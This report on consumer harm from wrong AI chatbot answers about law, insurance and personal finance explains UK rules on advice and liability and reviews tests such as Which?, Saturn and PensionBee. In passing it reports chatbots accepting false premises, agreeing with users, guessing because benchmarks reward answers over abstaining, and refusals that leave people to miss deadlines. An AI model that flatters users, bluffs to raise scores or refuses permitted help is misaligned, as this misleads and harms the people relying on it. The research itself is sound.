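# Wrong AI advice on law, insurance and personal finance: the harm to consumers and the rules proposed

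## What counts as advice and how a wrong answer becomes a loss

People ask AI chatbots about tax allowances, pensions, insurance claims, tenancy disputes and court cases, and get answers in seconds, often for free. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are general-purpose chatbots that their makers do not sell as legal or financial advisers. Many of their answers are right, but the wrong ones read just as smoothly, and someone who follows one may overpay tax, buy an unsuitable product or lose the right to bring a claim. Whether that person can get the money back depends largely on who supplied the answer and whether the law counts it as advice.

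### Information, guidance and advice

UK financial regulation uses the word "advice" more narrowly than ordinary speech, where almost any helpful answer counts. In a 2017 report for the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, which regulates UK financial firms), *Consumer explanations of "advice" and "guidance"*, the Financial Advice Working Group distinguishes guidance, which suggests what you could do, from advice, which recommends what you should do. Plain information only states facts and leaves the reader to decide what follows from them.

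Suppose someone asks, "I have £10,000 to save. Should I put it in an ISA?" (An ISA, or individual savings account, keeps interest and investment gains free of UK tax.) An answer that gives only information would explain the tax treatment, the annual limit on payments in and when the tax year ends. The FCA's handbook includes a similar worked example, in which a firm writes to customers near the end of the tax year to tell each one how much ISA allowance is left and the deadline for using it. The FCA thinks the letter is unlikely to be regulated advice if it is neutral.

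Someone giving guidance on the same question would go further. They might ask when the saver will need the money, then explain the merits and drawbacks of a savings account, an ISA and a pension, perhaps with a table of the best rates, but they would not recommend any of them. A regulated adviser would first build a full picture of the saver's finances and aims, then make a recommendation, say to keep £4,000 in a named savings account and put £6,000 into a named fund inside an ISA, and explain why it suits this person. Only an individual or firm with the regulator's permission may give regulated advice.

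The distinction determines who bears a loss. The Financial Advice Working Group explains that a customer who receives unsuitable advice can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. A customer who acts on accurate guidance and regrets the result generally has no grounds for complaint. The ombudsman can consider a complaint about inaccurate or misleading guidance only if the guidance came from a regulated source.

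Consumers do not reliably know whether they are getting guidance or advice. In the fourteen focus groups that the working group commissioned, many participants swapped the two meanings. According to the FCA, telling a customer that an investment is a very good buy can still be advice, even if the customer is also told that the choice is theirs. The FCA's *PERG 8.26 The investment must be a particular investment* leaves generic advice, such as financial planning or a view on whether to invest in Japan rather than Europe, outside the rules on investment advice. Yet bad financial planning can easily lose a consumer more money than a poor choice of fund. Since 6 April 2026 there has also been a regulated category called targeted support, which lets an authorised firm suggest a course of action designed for a group of customers in similar circumstances. *Targeted support and the advice gap*, by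 the law firm Freeths, places this category between guidance and advice.

Law also separates information from advice, though the line is less clear. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) describes legal advice as guidance on a client's rights, obligations and possible courses of action, based on the law and the client's situation. Telling a tenant that some rent increases can be challenged at a tribunal is information, while telling them to challenge their own increase and file before Friday is advice. US states generally reserve advice of that kind to licensed lawyers.

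### Who supplies the answer

A consumer may get an answer from a general-purpose chatbot, a bank's or insurer's customer chatbot, or a specialised advice tool, such as an automated investment adviser or a service that drafts court papers. All of them may run on the same underlying model. In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) distinguish the developer, which trains a model, from the provider, which offers it to the public, and note that a "downstream provider" may buy the model from another company and offer it to its own customers. An insurer that builds its claims assistant on an OpenAI model is a downstream provider, so its customers deal with a different company from the one whose model caused the error.

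Responsibility for a wrong answer tends to fall on the firm that has the customer relationship. A UK bank is responsible for its chatbot under the Consumer Duty, the rule that regulated financial firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA says the duty covers foreseeable harm from what a firm fails to do as well as from what it does, and applies even to help that falls short of a personal recommendation. An authorised online adviser is liable for an unsuitable recommendation just as a human adviser's firm would be. Only some specialised legal tools have a regulated firm behind them, and general-purpose chatbots normally do not. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA's board, found that consumers have limited awareness that formal routes to redress will not apply to general-purpose chatbots.

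A human adviser offers legal safeguards that a chatbot may not. The adviser holds a licence that a regulator can withdraw and owes the client a duty of care, so a careless answer can give the client a claim. Indemnity insurance helps to ensure that there is money to meet that claim. If a UK financial firm has collapsed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) may pay instead, though the FSCS uses "advice" to mean regulated advice, as distinct from guidance and money tips.

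In tests reported in *One Size Fits None* (2026), AI models set investment allocations mainly by clients' reported appetite for risk. Suitability standards also require an adviser to assess how much risk the client can afford. Two clients may both enjoy risk, but one who needs the money for next year's rent should not get the same portfolio as one who owns a house outright.

### Why wrong answers sound certain

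A high-confidence error is a wrong answer that the model gives with stated or implied certainty. It occurs when the model lacks something it needs but answers anyway. In law and personal finance, models often lack something they need.

Many of the rules soon go out of date. Governments revise tax allowances, benefit rates and contribution limits from year to year, and a model's training text contains years of old figures. A model trained before the UK introduced targeted support would have learnt that financial help there comes as either guidance or advice, which was true when people wrote the text. Courts discard old rules too, and *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) includes a sample answer that presents a real but former constitutional standard as current law. Web search reduces the problem if the chatbot runs a search and retrieves an up-to-date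 page.

An answer can also be wrong because it applies another country's rules. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. When instructed to give one direct answer, the models defaulted to the United States in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and to China in 53.3% of replies to Chinese ones. Without that instruction, replies in English often stayed general or compared countries. The prompts were bare noun phrases, less detailed than most real questions, so the percentages describe the models' defaults and do not measure how often a British or Canadian user gets American law. As evidence that such errors do happen, Wang and Suresh cite a report of Canadian accountants correcting guidance that applied US tax rules, and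 a guide to UK employment disputes that describes chatbots applying foreign law and missing tribunal deadlines.

Users also leave out facts, often because they do not know that the facts matter. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked eight law students and eight other undergraduates to read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each and then describe them from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as central to the dispute, and the others included 68.1%. This is weak evidence about people with disputes of their own, because the study had only sixteen students and they were recalling strangers' cases, but the gap is in the direction one would expect.

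More worryingly, when accounts were incomplete, three advanced models alerted the user to missing essential facts only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time, and in roughly two cases in five they predicted the verdict anyway. *RealFin* (2026) reports similar behaviour on multiple-choice finance questions that lacked a necessary condition. *Know Your Limits* (2026) explains that in legal reasoning, models fill the gap with an assumption of their own and treat a conclusion as proved when the text leaves it open. The user may never learn that the conclusion rests on an assumption.

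Sometimes the question itself contains the mistake. One test prompt in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. She joined the majority, but the faulty sample answer gives a reason for her dissent. A tenant who asks how soon they must leave, "now that my landlord has texted me notice", may be making the same kind of error, since the text may have no legal force. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that for people without lawyers, the most concerning and probably most likely outcome is that the model accepts the mistaken premise and builds on it. That claim is a judgement rather than a measurement. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that one small model, which runs on a user's own device, invented answers to most false-premise questions. Comparable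 small models did so far less often, so the fault is not inherent in the technology.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that two stages of development lead a model to answer when it lacks the information it needs. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The researchers prove, for a simplified setting, that its error rate on arbitrary facts after this stage is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get a capital city wrong, because capitals appear many times. By the same reasoning, a model should be reliable on the basic rate of income tax but not on an exemption that only one official page mentions.

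Later training is supposed to correct this, but developers choose between models partly by their scores on tests that give a point for a right answer and no penalty for a wrong one. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores higher. If the test instead deducts L points for each wrong answer, a guess with a probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a three-point penalty, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, and at 30% a guess loses 1.8 points on average. Someone asking about the deadline for an appeal would presumably want a threshold at least that high. Most of the popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined deduct nothing for wrong answers, which makes the threshold zero.

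Human ratings used in training push models the same way. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that they also prefer answers that agree with them. An answer that agrees with the user is particularly risky in a legal dispute, where each side usually believes it is right.

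How well an answer is written does not show whether it is correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee thought the style and language exceptionally good, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions.

### The chain from answer to loss

A wrong answer costs nothing until somebody relies on it. The user has to miss the error, then act on the answer, and the action has to cost something. Multiplying the steps together gives the expected loss for each question asked:

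Expected loss per question = P(wrong) × P(unnoticed given wrong) × P(acted on given unnoticed) × average cost

P stands for probability, and "given" means that each probability applies only to the cases left from the step before. These invented figures show the arithmetic. People ask a chatbot 1,000 questions and it gets 20% wrong, or 200. The users fail to notice 70% of those errors, leaving 140. They act on 30% of the 140, which produces 42 losses. At an average of £400 each, the total is £16,800, or £16.80 per question.

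Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the loss if the others stay the same, but they may not. Suppose a new version of the chatbot makes half as many errors, and users trust it more as a result. It now gets 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong, and users miss 90 of those errors and act on half of those they miss. That makes 45 losses, three more than before. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a better accuracy score does not by itself establish that consumers are safer.

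The average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. The £16,800 could consist of 42 losses of £400, or of 41 losses of £100 and one of £12,700. A household can absorb £100, but the large loss might be a botched pension withdrawal or the loss of a home. Research is also most likely to miss the large loss. If it occurs once in 1,000 questions, a study that follows 300 questions has about a 74% chance of including no such case. Some losses, such as losing the right to have a case heard, can't be priced at all.

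Harms of omission are even harder to see. "Acted on" has to include doing nothing because the chatbot implied there was nothing to do. A householder whose chatbot wrongly says their policy excludes burst pipes never makes the claim, so there is no refusal letter and nothing for an ombudsman to review. In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, the finance professor Pawan Jain imagines Suzy, a 63-year-old who follows a chatbot's suggestion to claim her US Social Security pension at once and never calls a financial planner. The chatbot may have ignored her younger spouse's poor health, which can change the right answer. If so, she will not find out for years, if ever. Economists use the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the buyer often cannot judge, even afterwards.

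The formula also leaves out the losses from refusals and the gains from right answers. A tenant who is told only that the chatbot cannot discuss housing law may miss a deadline, just as one given the wrong date might. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) starts with the potential gains and examines whether models can supply advice that is affordable, widely accessible, personalised and good, with effects that build up over a lifetime. The fair comparison is with what people would have done otherwise, and most would not have consulted a professional. Mills puts the share of UK consumers who use traditional financial advice at 9%.

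Different kinds of research measure different terms of the formula.

| Term | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| P(wrong) | Answer tests, in which experts mark chatbots' replies to set questions | Whether real users ask such questions, and with how much detail |
| P(unnoticed given wrong) | Experiments that show laypeople right and wrong answers | Whether people check more carefully when their own money is at stake |
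| P(acted on given unnoticed) | Experiments that ask for a decision; surveys of what people did | Surveys rarely separate wrong answers from right ones |
| Average cost | Surveys of reported losses; court records and complaints | Losses that nobody noticed, and the number of questions behind each recorded loss |

Figures from separate rows can't safely be combined. For example, multiplying an error rate on hard tax questions by the share of people in a budgeting survey who acted on advice gives a number that doesn't apply to any real group. Court records can show every step from a wrong answer to the resulting loss, but they come mostly from disputes in which a judge or an opponent caught the error.

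## Tests of chatbot answers on money and insurance

Since late 2025, four tests have measured how often chatbots are wrong about British personal finance, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, chatbots failed 57% of the time, while in another 89% of their answers were broadly accurate. The tests used different questions and different definitions of a wrong answer, and the definitions account for much of the gap.

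### Who ran the tests

The consumer organisation Which? ran two tests of chatbot answers. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes the first, from September 2025, which covered money and three other subjects. The second, in 2026, covered only money. *Artificial Authority* (2026) is by Saturn, a London company that sells AI software to financial advice firms. PensionBee, a pension provider, tested answers to pension questions only, and Actuarial Post reports the results in *One in ten AI pension answers could be potentially harmful*.

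| Tester | Questions | Tools | Marking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which?, 2025 | 40, on money, law, health, and consumer rights and travel | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Meta AI, Perplexity | Expert marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility | Perplexity highest at 71%, Meta AI lowest |
| Which?, 2026 | 15, on money | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, AI Overviews, Perplexity | 20 marks each for accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility | Overall scores of 60% to 68% |
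| Saturn, 2026 | 121, on money, each asked five times | 18 free and paid models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok | Pass only if every required point is present | 43% passed |
| PensionBee, 2026 | 45, on pensions, each asked three times | Free ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini | Up to three marks for accuracy, plus a separate judgement of potential harm | 89% scored two or three; 11% potentially harmful |

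Saturn has the most to gain from bad results. It serves more than 750 advice firms, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). In July, Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) reported that the company was pitching a product to make regulated advice cheaper to deliver. The launch was due in September, the month the test came out. The other two have less to gain, though PensionBee sells pensions and Which? sells subscriptions to its own money guidance. Such interests are more likely to affect which questions are chosen and where the pass mark is set than how any one answer is marked.

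### What counts as wrong

Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so a model could get most of these points right and still fail most questions. For example, a model that gets each point right 90% of the time, with independent misses, would pass 43% of the answers that need eight points (0.9⁸) and 12% of those that need twenty (0.9²⁰). These match the pass rates Saturn reported, 43% for all its questions and 12% for the hard ones. However, the point counts in this example are invented, and real misses tend to cluster.

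The breakdown of failures supports that reading. Randall reports that 37.1% of the failed answers were generally incomplete and a further 18.4% lacked a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures and out-of-date guidance 2.3%. If each failure belongs to only one category, then out of every 100 answers, 43 passed, about 32 failed because something was missing, three or four contained an invented rule, and one relied on outdated guidance. The other 21 or so failed for reasons such as a miscalculation or a missing risk warning. "Wrong or incomplete 57% of the time" is therefore a more accurate summary than "wrong 57% of the time".

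PensionBee's results show why it is still defensible to count omissions as failures. Two experts scored 539 answers for accuracy and judged whether following each one could cost a saver money or lead to an irreversible mistake. They judged 57 answers potentially harmful, but 33 of those were broadly accurate, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed more than half of them. Accurate answers were still much less likely to be harmful. The rounded percentages imply that about 480 answers were broadly accurate and 59 were not, which means roughly 7% of the accurate answers were potentially harmful, compared with 41% of the rest.

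One answer, for example, left out that anyone transferring a defined benefit pension (one that promises an income for life) worth more than £30,000 must by law take regulated advice. Another, on paying a large bonus into a pension, explained "carry forward", which lets savers use allowances left over from earlier years, but not that savers get tax relief on their own contributions only up to 100% of their UK earnings. Someone who earns £40,000 and has £100,000 of unused allowance could read that answer, pay in £100,000 and get relief on only £40,000.

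Omissions were also more harmful when the question hinted at financial trouble. On those questions, potentially harmful answers outnumbered inaccurate ones by about three to one. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* reports that Saturn found something similar with debt. Models recommended clearing the debts with the highest interest rates first. That is sound for a borrower who can pay all the bills, but someone behind on rent or council tax has to deal with those first or risk eviction and bailiffs.

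In the 2026 Which? test, Gemini came top with an overall score of 68%, followed by Copilot on 66%, Google's AI Overviews on 63%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity on 60%. For accuracy alone, the scores ran from 67% for Gemini down to 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity. Perplexity scored only 47% for ethical responsibility. The accuracy score is an average mark, not the share of answers that were right. A score of 58% is an average of 11.6 marks out of 20, which could come from fifteen decent answers with a flaw in each or from a mixture of perfect and useless ones.

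Perplexity came first in the previous Which? test but tied for last in this one. The questions, criteria and software versions had changed between the tests, so the fall is weak evidence that Perplexity got worse. The change suggests that one ranking is not enough to choose a chatbot for money questions.

Google objected that 15 queries are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that its own tests, with web search switched on, gave different results. Both objections have some merit. Josh Wilson, who ran the 2026 test, accepted in an interview with Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that it was a snapshot, but argued that the scope for harm is still enormous if even one user in ten or twenty gets answers like these. His argument is a fair defence of publishing the errors, but it doesn't show that the 60% or 68% rate applies to users in general.

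### Where the errors fall

Chatbots did best on questions that many websites answer the same way. Which? gave them their highest combined marks for tips on paying off debt, how equity release works (a way for older homeowners to take money out of their homes) and how much the state pension is worth. PensionBee found accuracy above 96% on questions about paying into a pension and taking money out, and 5% or less of the answers were potentially harmful. Eight of its 45 questions accounted for two-thirds of all its flags for potential harm.

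Saturn's pass rates also fell as the questions got harder, but from a lower starting point. On general questions that needed no calculation, 54% of answers passed. On hard questions, which combined several tax rules and asked for precise figures, 12% passed. Part of that drop is due to real difficulty, and part is probably because a complicated question has more required points to miss.

Chatbots make mistakes with figures that change, even when the question is simple. Asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT recommended a product that did not exist, Copilot quoted inaccurate rates, and the other three tools failed to find the best deals. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. A higher-rate taxpayer with a taxable gain of £10,000 on shares owes £2,400 at the correct rate of 24%, not the £2,000 produced by the old 20% rate.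 ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports the same weakness outside finance. The charity put 22 factual and civic questions to leading chatbots, and some presented outdated information as current.

Some errors began with a false premise in the user's question. In its 2025 test, Which? asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", although the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the figure and suggested how to invest all of it. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and Meta AI and Perplexity also offered ideas for the remaining £5,000.

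Paying £5,000 too much into an ISA breaks the rules of HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, but would not necessarily cost the saver much. Tax is at stake only on what the extra £5,000 earns. At 4% interest it would earn £200 a year, on which a 40% taxpayer would owe £80. Many savers would owe nothing, because some interest is tax-free outside an ISA as well.

Answering for the wrong country was a more expensive mistake. Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. UK insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years. The shorter period came from a real market, so a British reader would see nothing odd in the answer. The tests otherwise cover little insurance. It was one of eight topics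 in the 15 questions that Which? asked in 2026.

The tools were better at asking for information that was obviously missing. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for salary and deposit, and Gemini and AI Overviews asked for salary. This looks more encouraging than the legal experiment, in which advanced models seldom warned users about missing facts, but other gaps are less obvious than a salary, which every mortgage calculator asks for.

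WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* describes how Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, told a model that her husband was joining her firm and asked how to structure the business. The model confidently recommended an S corporation, an American company form with some tax advantages. Harrison, who knew from her work which details to add, kept adding them, and by the end the model recommended an LLC, a different type of company.

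Asking the same question again can also change the answer. PensionBee put each question to each chatbot three times. The chatbots earned full marks on 72% of answers, but a chatbot earned full marks on all three attempts at the same question only 48% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 72% chance of full marks, that figure would be 37%. So some questions were reliably easy and others reliably hard, while on the rest the result varied by chance between attempts. A user who asks only once cannot tell which kind of question they have asked.

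### Free, paid and superseded models

In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%. The overall failure rate across 17 models was 57%, which implies that about ten were free and seven were paid. A different mix would have changed the overall rate by several percentage points. Saturn excluded an eighteenth model from that rate because its developer had retired it.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025, almost a year before the test was published, did worst, failing 82% of the time. Claude Opus 5, a paid model set to reason before answering, did best, failing 39% of the time overall and 67% on hard questions. Age and size don't fully explain the results, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not small, failed 73% of the time. The best free model, a version of ChatGPT-5.6 Luna, failed 56% of the time.

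People who cannot afford an adviser are likely to use a free chatbot, so results for free models matter more to consumer harm than results for the best model on sale. Test results also go out of date quickly. In *Top Chatbots Are Giving Horrible Financial Advice*, Al-Sibai reported on a test in which researchers put 12 finance questions to four leading models of early 2025, including ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 Beta. Developers have since replaced all four, and hardly anyone still uses them.

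### Different advice for different people

An answer can be sound in general and still vary for reasons unrelated to the user's finances. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* summarises a study by Swarn Chatterjee and Brenda Cude of that university and Gianni Nicolini of the University of Rome Tor Vergata. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity three American scenarios: how large an emergency fund a family should hold, how a cautious investor should invest $300,000, and how fast a retired couple should draw on their savings. The versions of each scenario differed only in the person's race and gender.

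ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people. Meta AI steered women towards safer portfolios with fewer shares, and DeepSeek advised African Americans to hold no cash in the investment scenario. Claude recommended an emergency fund of $37,500 for everyone, about $10,000 more than the other chatbots did on average. Chatterjee suggests that a model may predict that a man from a minority group will take longer to find a new job, and so recommend a larger fund. If so, the user never sees that reasoning and cannot say that it does not apply to them.

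Chatbots' answers also vary by chance, so comparisons of this kind are hard to interpret without many repeats. In *AI Financial Advice*, researchers sent the same person's prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 five times, and the recommended share of wealth in equities (company shares) typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. A gap of a few points between one answer to a man and one answer to a woman could easily be due to chance.

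The same researchers ran a cleaner test of gender. They took prompts written by ordinary Americans, kept the 83% that did not reveal the writer's gender, and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The female label lowered the recommended share in diversified equity funds by 0.54 percentage points, or $270 on a $50,000 portfolio. Whatever the label, prompts written by women produced a share 0.96 points lower than prompts written by men. So about a third of the combined gap came from the model's response to gender and two-thirds from what people asked. Race labels had no detectable effect in GPT-5.2. This casts some doubt on how far the Georgia results on race extend to other models, but it does not contradict the results for DeepSeek or Copilot.

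### Two losses worked through

Actuarial Post reports that one mistake by Claude Haiku 4.5 about pension tax rules could have left a saver facing a £17,500 charge from HMRC. Paying too much into a pension can lead to a charge of that size. Most people can put in up to £60,000 a year before a charge applies. The limit drops to £10,000 for a saver who has begun to draw taxable income flexibly from a defined contribution pension. The value of this type of pension depends on what is paid in and how the investments perform.

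Suppose a 58-year-old who has already drawn such income asks a chatbot how much they can pay in this year, and the answer gives the general limit. (This is an illustration and not Saturn's own case.) They pay in £53,750, which is £43,750 too much. HMRC charges income tax on the excess, here at 40%:

£43,750 × 0.40 = £17,500

The charge is larger than the lasting loss because it takes back 40% tax relief that the saver should not have received on the same £43,750. The lasting loss arises because the money is now in a pension and will face income tax again when it is withdrawn. If a quarter of it comes out tax-free and the saver pays 20% on the rest, the extra tax is £43,750 × 0.75 × 0.20, or about £6,560, before any investment growth. In the meantime, the saver has to find £17,500 in cash to pay the charge. Few people have £53,750 to pay into a pension in one year, so this is one of the rare,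 large losses that do not show up in an average.

When a customer puts a chatbot's wrong answer on an insurance form, the loss appears only when they claim. The Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 requires UK consumers to take reasonable care not to misrepresent facts when they buy a policy. The insurer has a remedy if a consumer fails to take that care and it can show that the correct information would have changed its decision or its terms. For a careless mistake, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done with the correct information.

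Take a traveller who had treatment for a heart condition eighteen months ago. The form asks about the past two years, but the traveller has read in a chatbot's answer that insurers look back 180 days at most, and ticks "no". The insurer charges £300 for an annual policy. With the right answer it would have charged £500. The traveller later claims £10,000 for hospital bills abroad, and the Act lets the insurer scale the payment down by the ratio of the two premiums:

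£10,000 × (£300 ÷ £500) = £6,000

The traveller bears £4,000 of the bills, or £3,800 after counting the £200 saved on the premium. The reduction applies even if the claim is for a broken leg. If the insurer would have sold the policy only with heart conditions excluded, it could treat the exclusion as part of the contract, refusing a heart claim but paying for the broken leg in full. If it would not have covered the traveller at all, it could refuse every claim and return the £300 premium. An insurer that proves a deliberate or reckless misstatement can refuse every claim and usually keep the premium too.

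A traveller who took reasonable care would get the full £10,000. The standard under the Act is the care a reasonable consumer would take, and one of the listed factors is how clear and specific the insurer's questions were. Relying on the chatbot is a weak excuse here because the form gave the two-year period. It would be a better excuse if the form had asked vaguely about "recent" conditions and the traveller had tried to find out what that meant.

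### Compared with what?

None of the four British tests includes a human score on the same questions. Which? presented its 2026 test as a contest between chatbots and its own expert journalists, but the journalists only marked the chatbots' answers. So a 57% failure rate can't show whether people do worse with a chatbot than with a search engine, a relative or a guess. Those are the realistic alternatives for most people, because few take regulated advice.

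*AI Financial Advice* comes closest to answering the question for saving and investing, though it relies on simulation. The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts describing their finances and asking for advice on spending and investing, and kept 952 of the responses. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until death, at 90 at the latest, with realistic pay rises, job losses and market returns. For each simulated year, the program matched every person with a prompt from someone of similar age, income and employment status, updated the figures in it and sent it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model turned the written advice into dollar amounts, and the simulated person followed it exactly.

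Simulated savers who followed the advice generally ended up closer to what economists recommend than the survey respondents were. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while nearly all the simulated savers had more than that by age 30. A third of respondents held no equities, while nearly all the simulated savers held some, mostly through diversified funds, and reduced their holdings after about age 45. The lead author, Taha Choukhmane, told WNYC, "It gets a lot of things right." The main results held when the team repeated the exercise with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

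Much of the benefit depends on following the advice repeatedly. If respondents applied it once to their current finances, the share who own equities would rise by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Ownership becomes nearly universal among people who ask every year for decades and follow the advice every time.

The advice was weakest after a shock. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, GPT-5.2 advised them to cut their spending by about half too, even when they had ample savings. In the economists' model, spending hardly falls, because people draw on the savings they built up for that purpose. GPT-5.2's advice also tended to direct new savings and leave existing investments unchanged, so a portfolio that had become riskier than intended because share prices rose usually stayed that way.

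Retirement advice was also too cautious by the economists' standard. More than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings a year, in line with a popular rule of thumb. The economists summarise this caution with a discount factor, which measures how much a person values spending next year relative to spending now. With a factor of 0.96, $100 of spending next year is worth $96 of spending today. GPT-5.2's advice implied a factor of 1.034, which would make it worth $103.40, though few people value later spending more than spending now.

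All seven chatbots in the Georgia study also recommended withdrawing 4%, which Chatterjee and colleagues counted as sound because it matches traditional planning advice. An economist could consider the same answer flawed. For questions of judgement, unlike questions about a tax limit, whether an answer is marked wrong depends partly on who assesses it.

Users' own prompts caused some of these faults. When the researchers used a structured prompt instead, with full financial details and a request for professional planning advice, spending became smoother and the discount factor fell to 0.99, but the failure to rebalance remained. People who write weaker prompts may also gain less. Prompts from respondents who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60, mainly because the model recommended fewer equities.

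The simulation and the British tests are compatible because they measure different things. The simulated world has four types of asset, a flat tax on investment returns and no insurance, housing or credit decisions. A chatbot that misstated a pension limit would fail that question in Saturn's test, but nobody in the simulation would lose money because of it. The simulation also didn't involve real people deciding whether to follow the advice. GPT-5.2 may help someone who has never saved and still be risky for someone about to make a large, irreversible payment under a complicated rule.

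*AI Financial Advice* cites evidence that human advisers, too, sometimes give poor advice and are often expensive. In one study it cites, *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors posing as clients to financial advisers. The advisers tended to encourage clients who chased recent high returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already held cheap, diversified ones.

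Commission may not be the whole explanation. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero found in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021) that Canadian advisers typically invested their own money in the same way, trading often and choosing expensive funds. GPT-5.2's preference for diversified funds compares well with that. But chatbots are subject to commercial influence too. When Which? asked how to sell a home quickly, Copilot displayed a paid link to a company that buys houses for cash, often below the open-market price. Laughlin reports that when Which? asked in the 2025 test how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to firms that charge high fees as well as to HMRC's free tool.

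## Tests of chatbot answers on legal questions

A mistake about law can make someone lose a claim entirely, because a court may refuse to hear a case filed late or in the wrong place, whereas a mistake about tax usually costs a sum that can be calculated afterwards. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* argues that tests of legal tools for the public should check whether the tools prevent such legal mistakes, since the public, unlike lawyers, does not know how to check whether a case is still good law. Many existing tests use questions that lawyers wrote for other lawyers.

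### What each kind of error costs

| Error | What it can cost a layperson | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented case or statute | A failed argument, and sometimes a penalty from the court | The user, by searching for it |
| A real rule that no longer applies | Time and fees spent on a right that has gone, or a new right left unused | The user, if an official page gives the current rule |
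| Law from another place | The wrong form, court or remedy | The user, if the answer names the place or the statute |
| A wrong deadline or notice period | The whole claim | The user, but only if they know which deadline applies |
| Correct law applied to the wrong facts | A better option missed, or a step that makes things worse | Usually only a lawyer |

An outdated rule is harder to catch than an invented case, because a search finds nothing for the invented case but can still find a rule that was once real. Outdated rules are common in some fields. *ImmigrationQA* (2026), a set of questions and answers on US immigration law, marks 47.6% of its training examples as time-sensitive, meaning that a change in policy could make the answer wrong.

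Legal deadlines are easy to look up, but it can be hard to tell which one applies. In the UK, someone owed wages may have a short deadline at an employment tribunal and a much longer one in a civil court. An answer based on the wrong facts may also be accurate but not apply to the user. For example, a chatbot might correctly explain how much notice a tenant must get before eviction, when the user is a lodger in the landlord's own home and has fewer rights. The user may not know that the law treats lodgers and tenants differently.

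### From invented cases to misread ones

Early researchers worried mainly about invented citations. In 2024, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reported that general-purpose chatbots made things up in response to 58% to 82% of legal queries, and specialised legal tools did so for at least one in six. Developers have since replaced those models, and wholly invented law was already rare in a different kind of test later in 2024.

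In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions that people had posted on Reddit about housing, employment, family, crime and traffic, and condensed each to a few neutral sentences. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer each one for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and to cite and summarise a supporting law. Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that did not exist. But when two qualified lawyers looked up the cited passages, they found serious errors in 36% of the answers and minor ones in another 18%.

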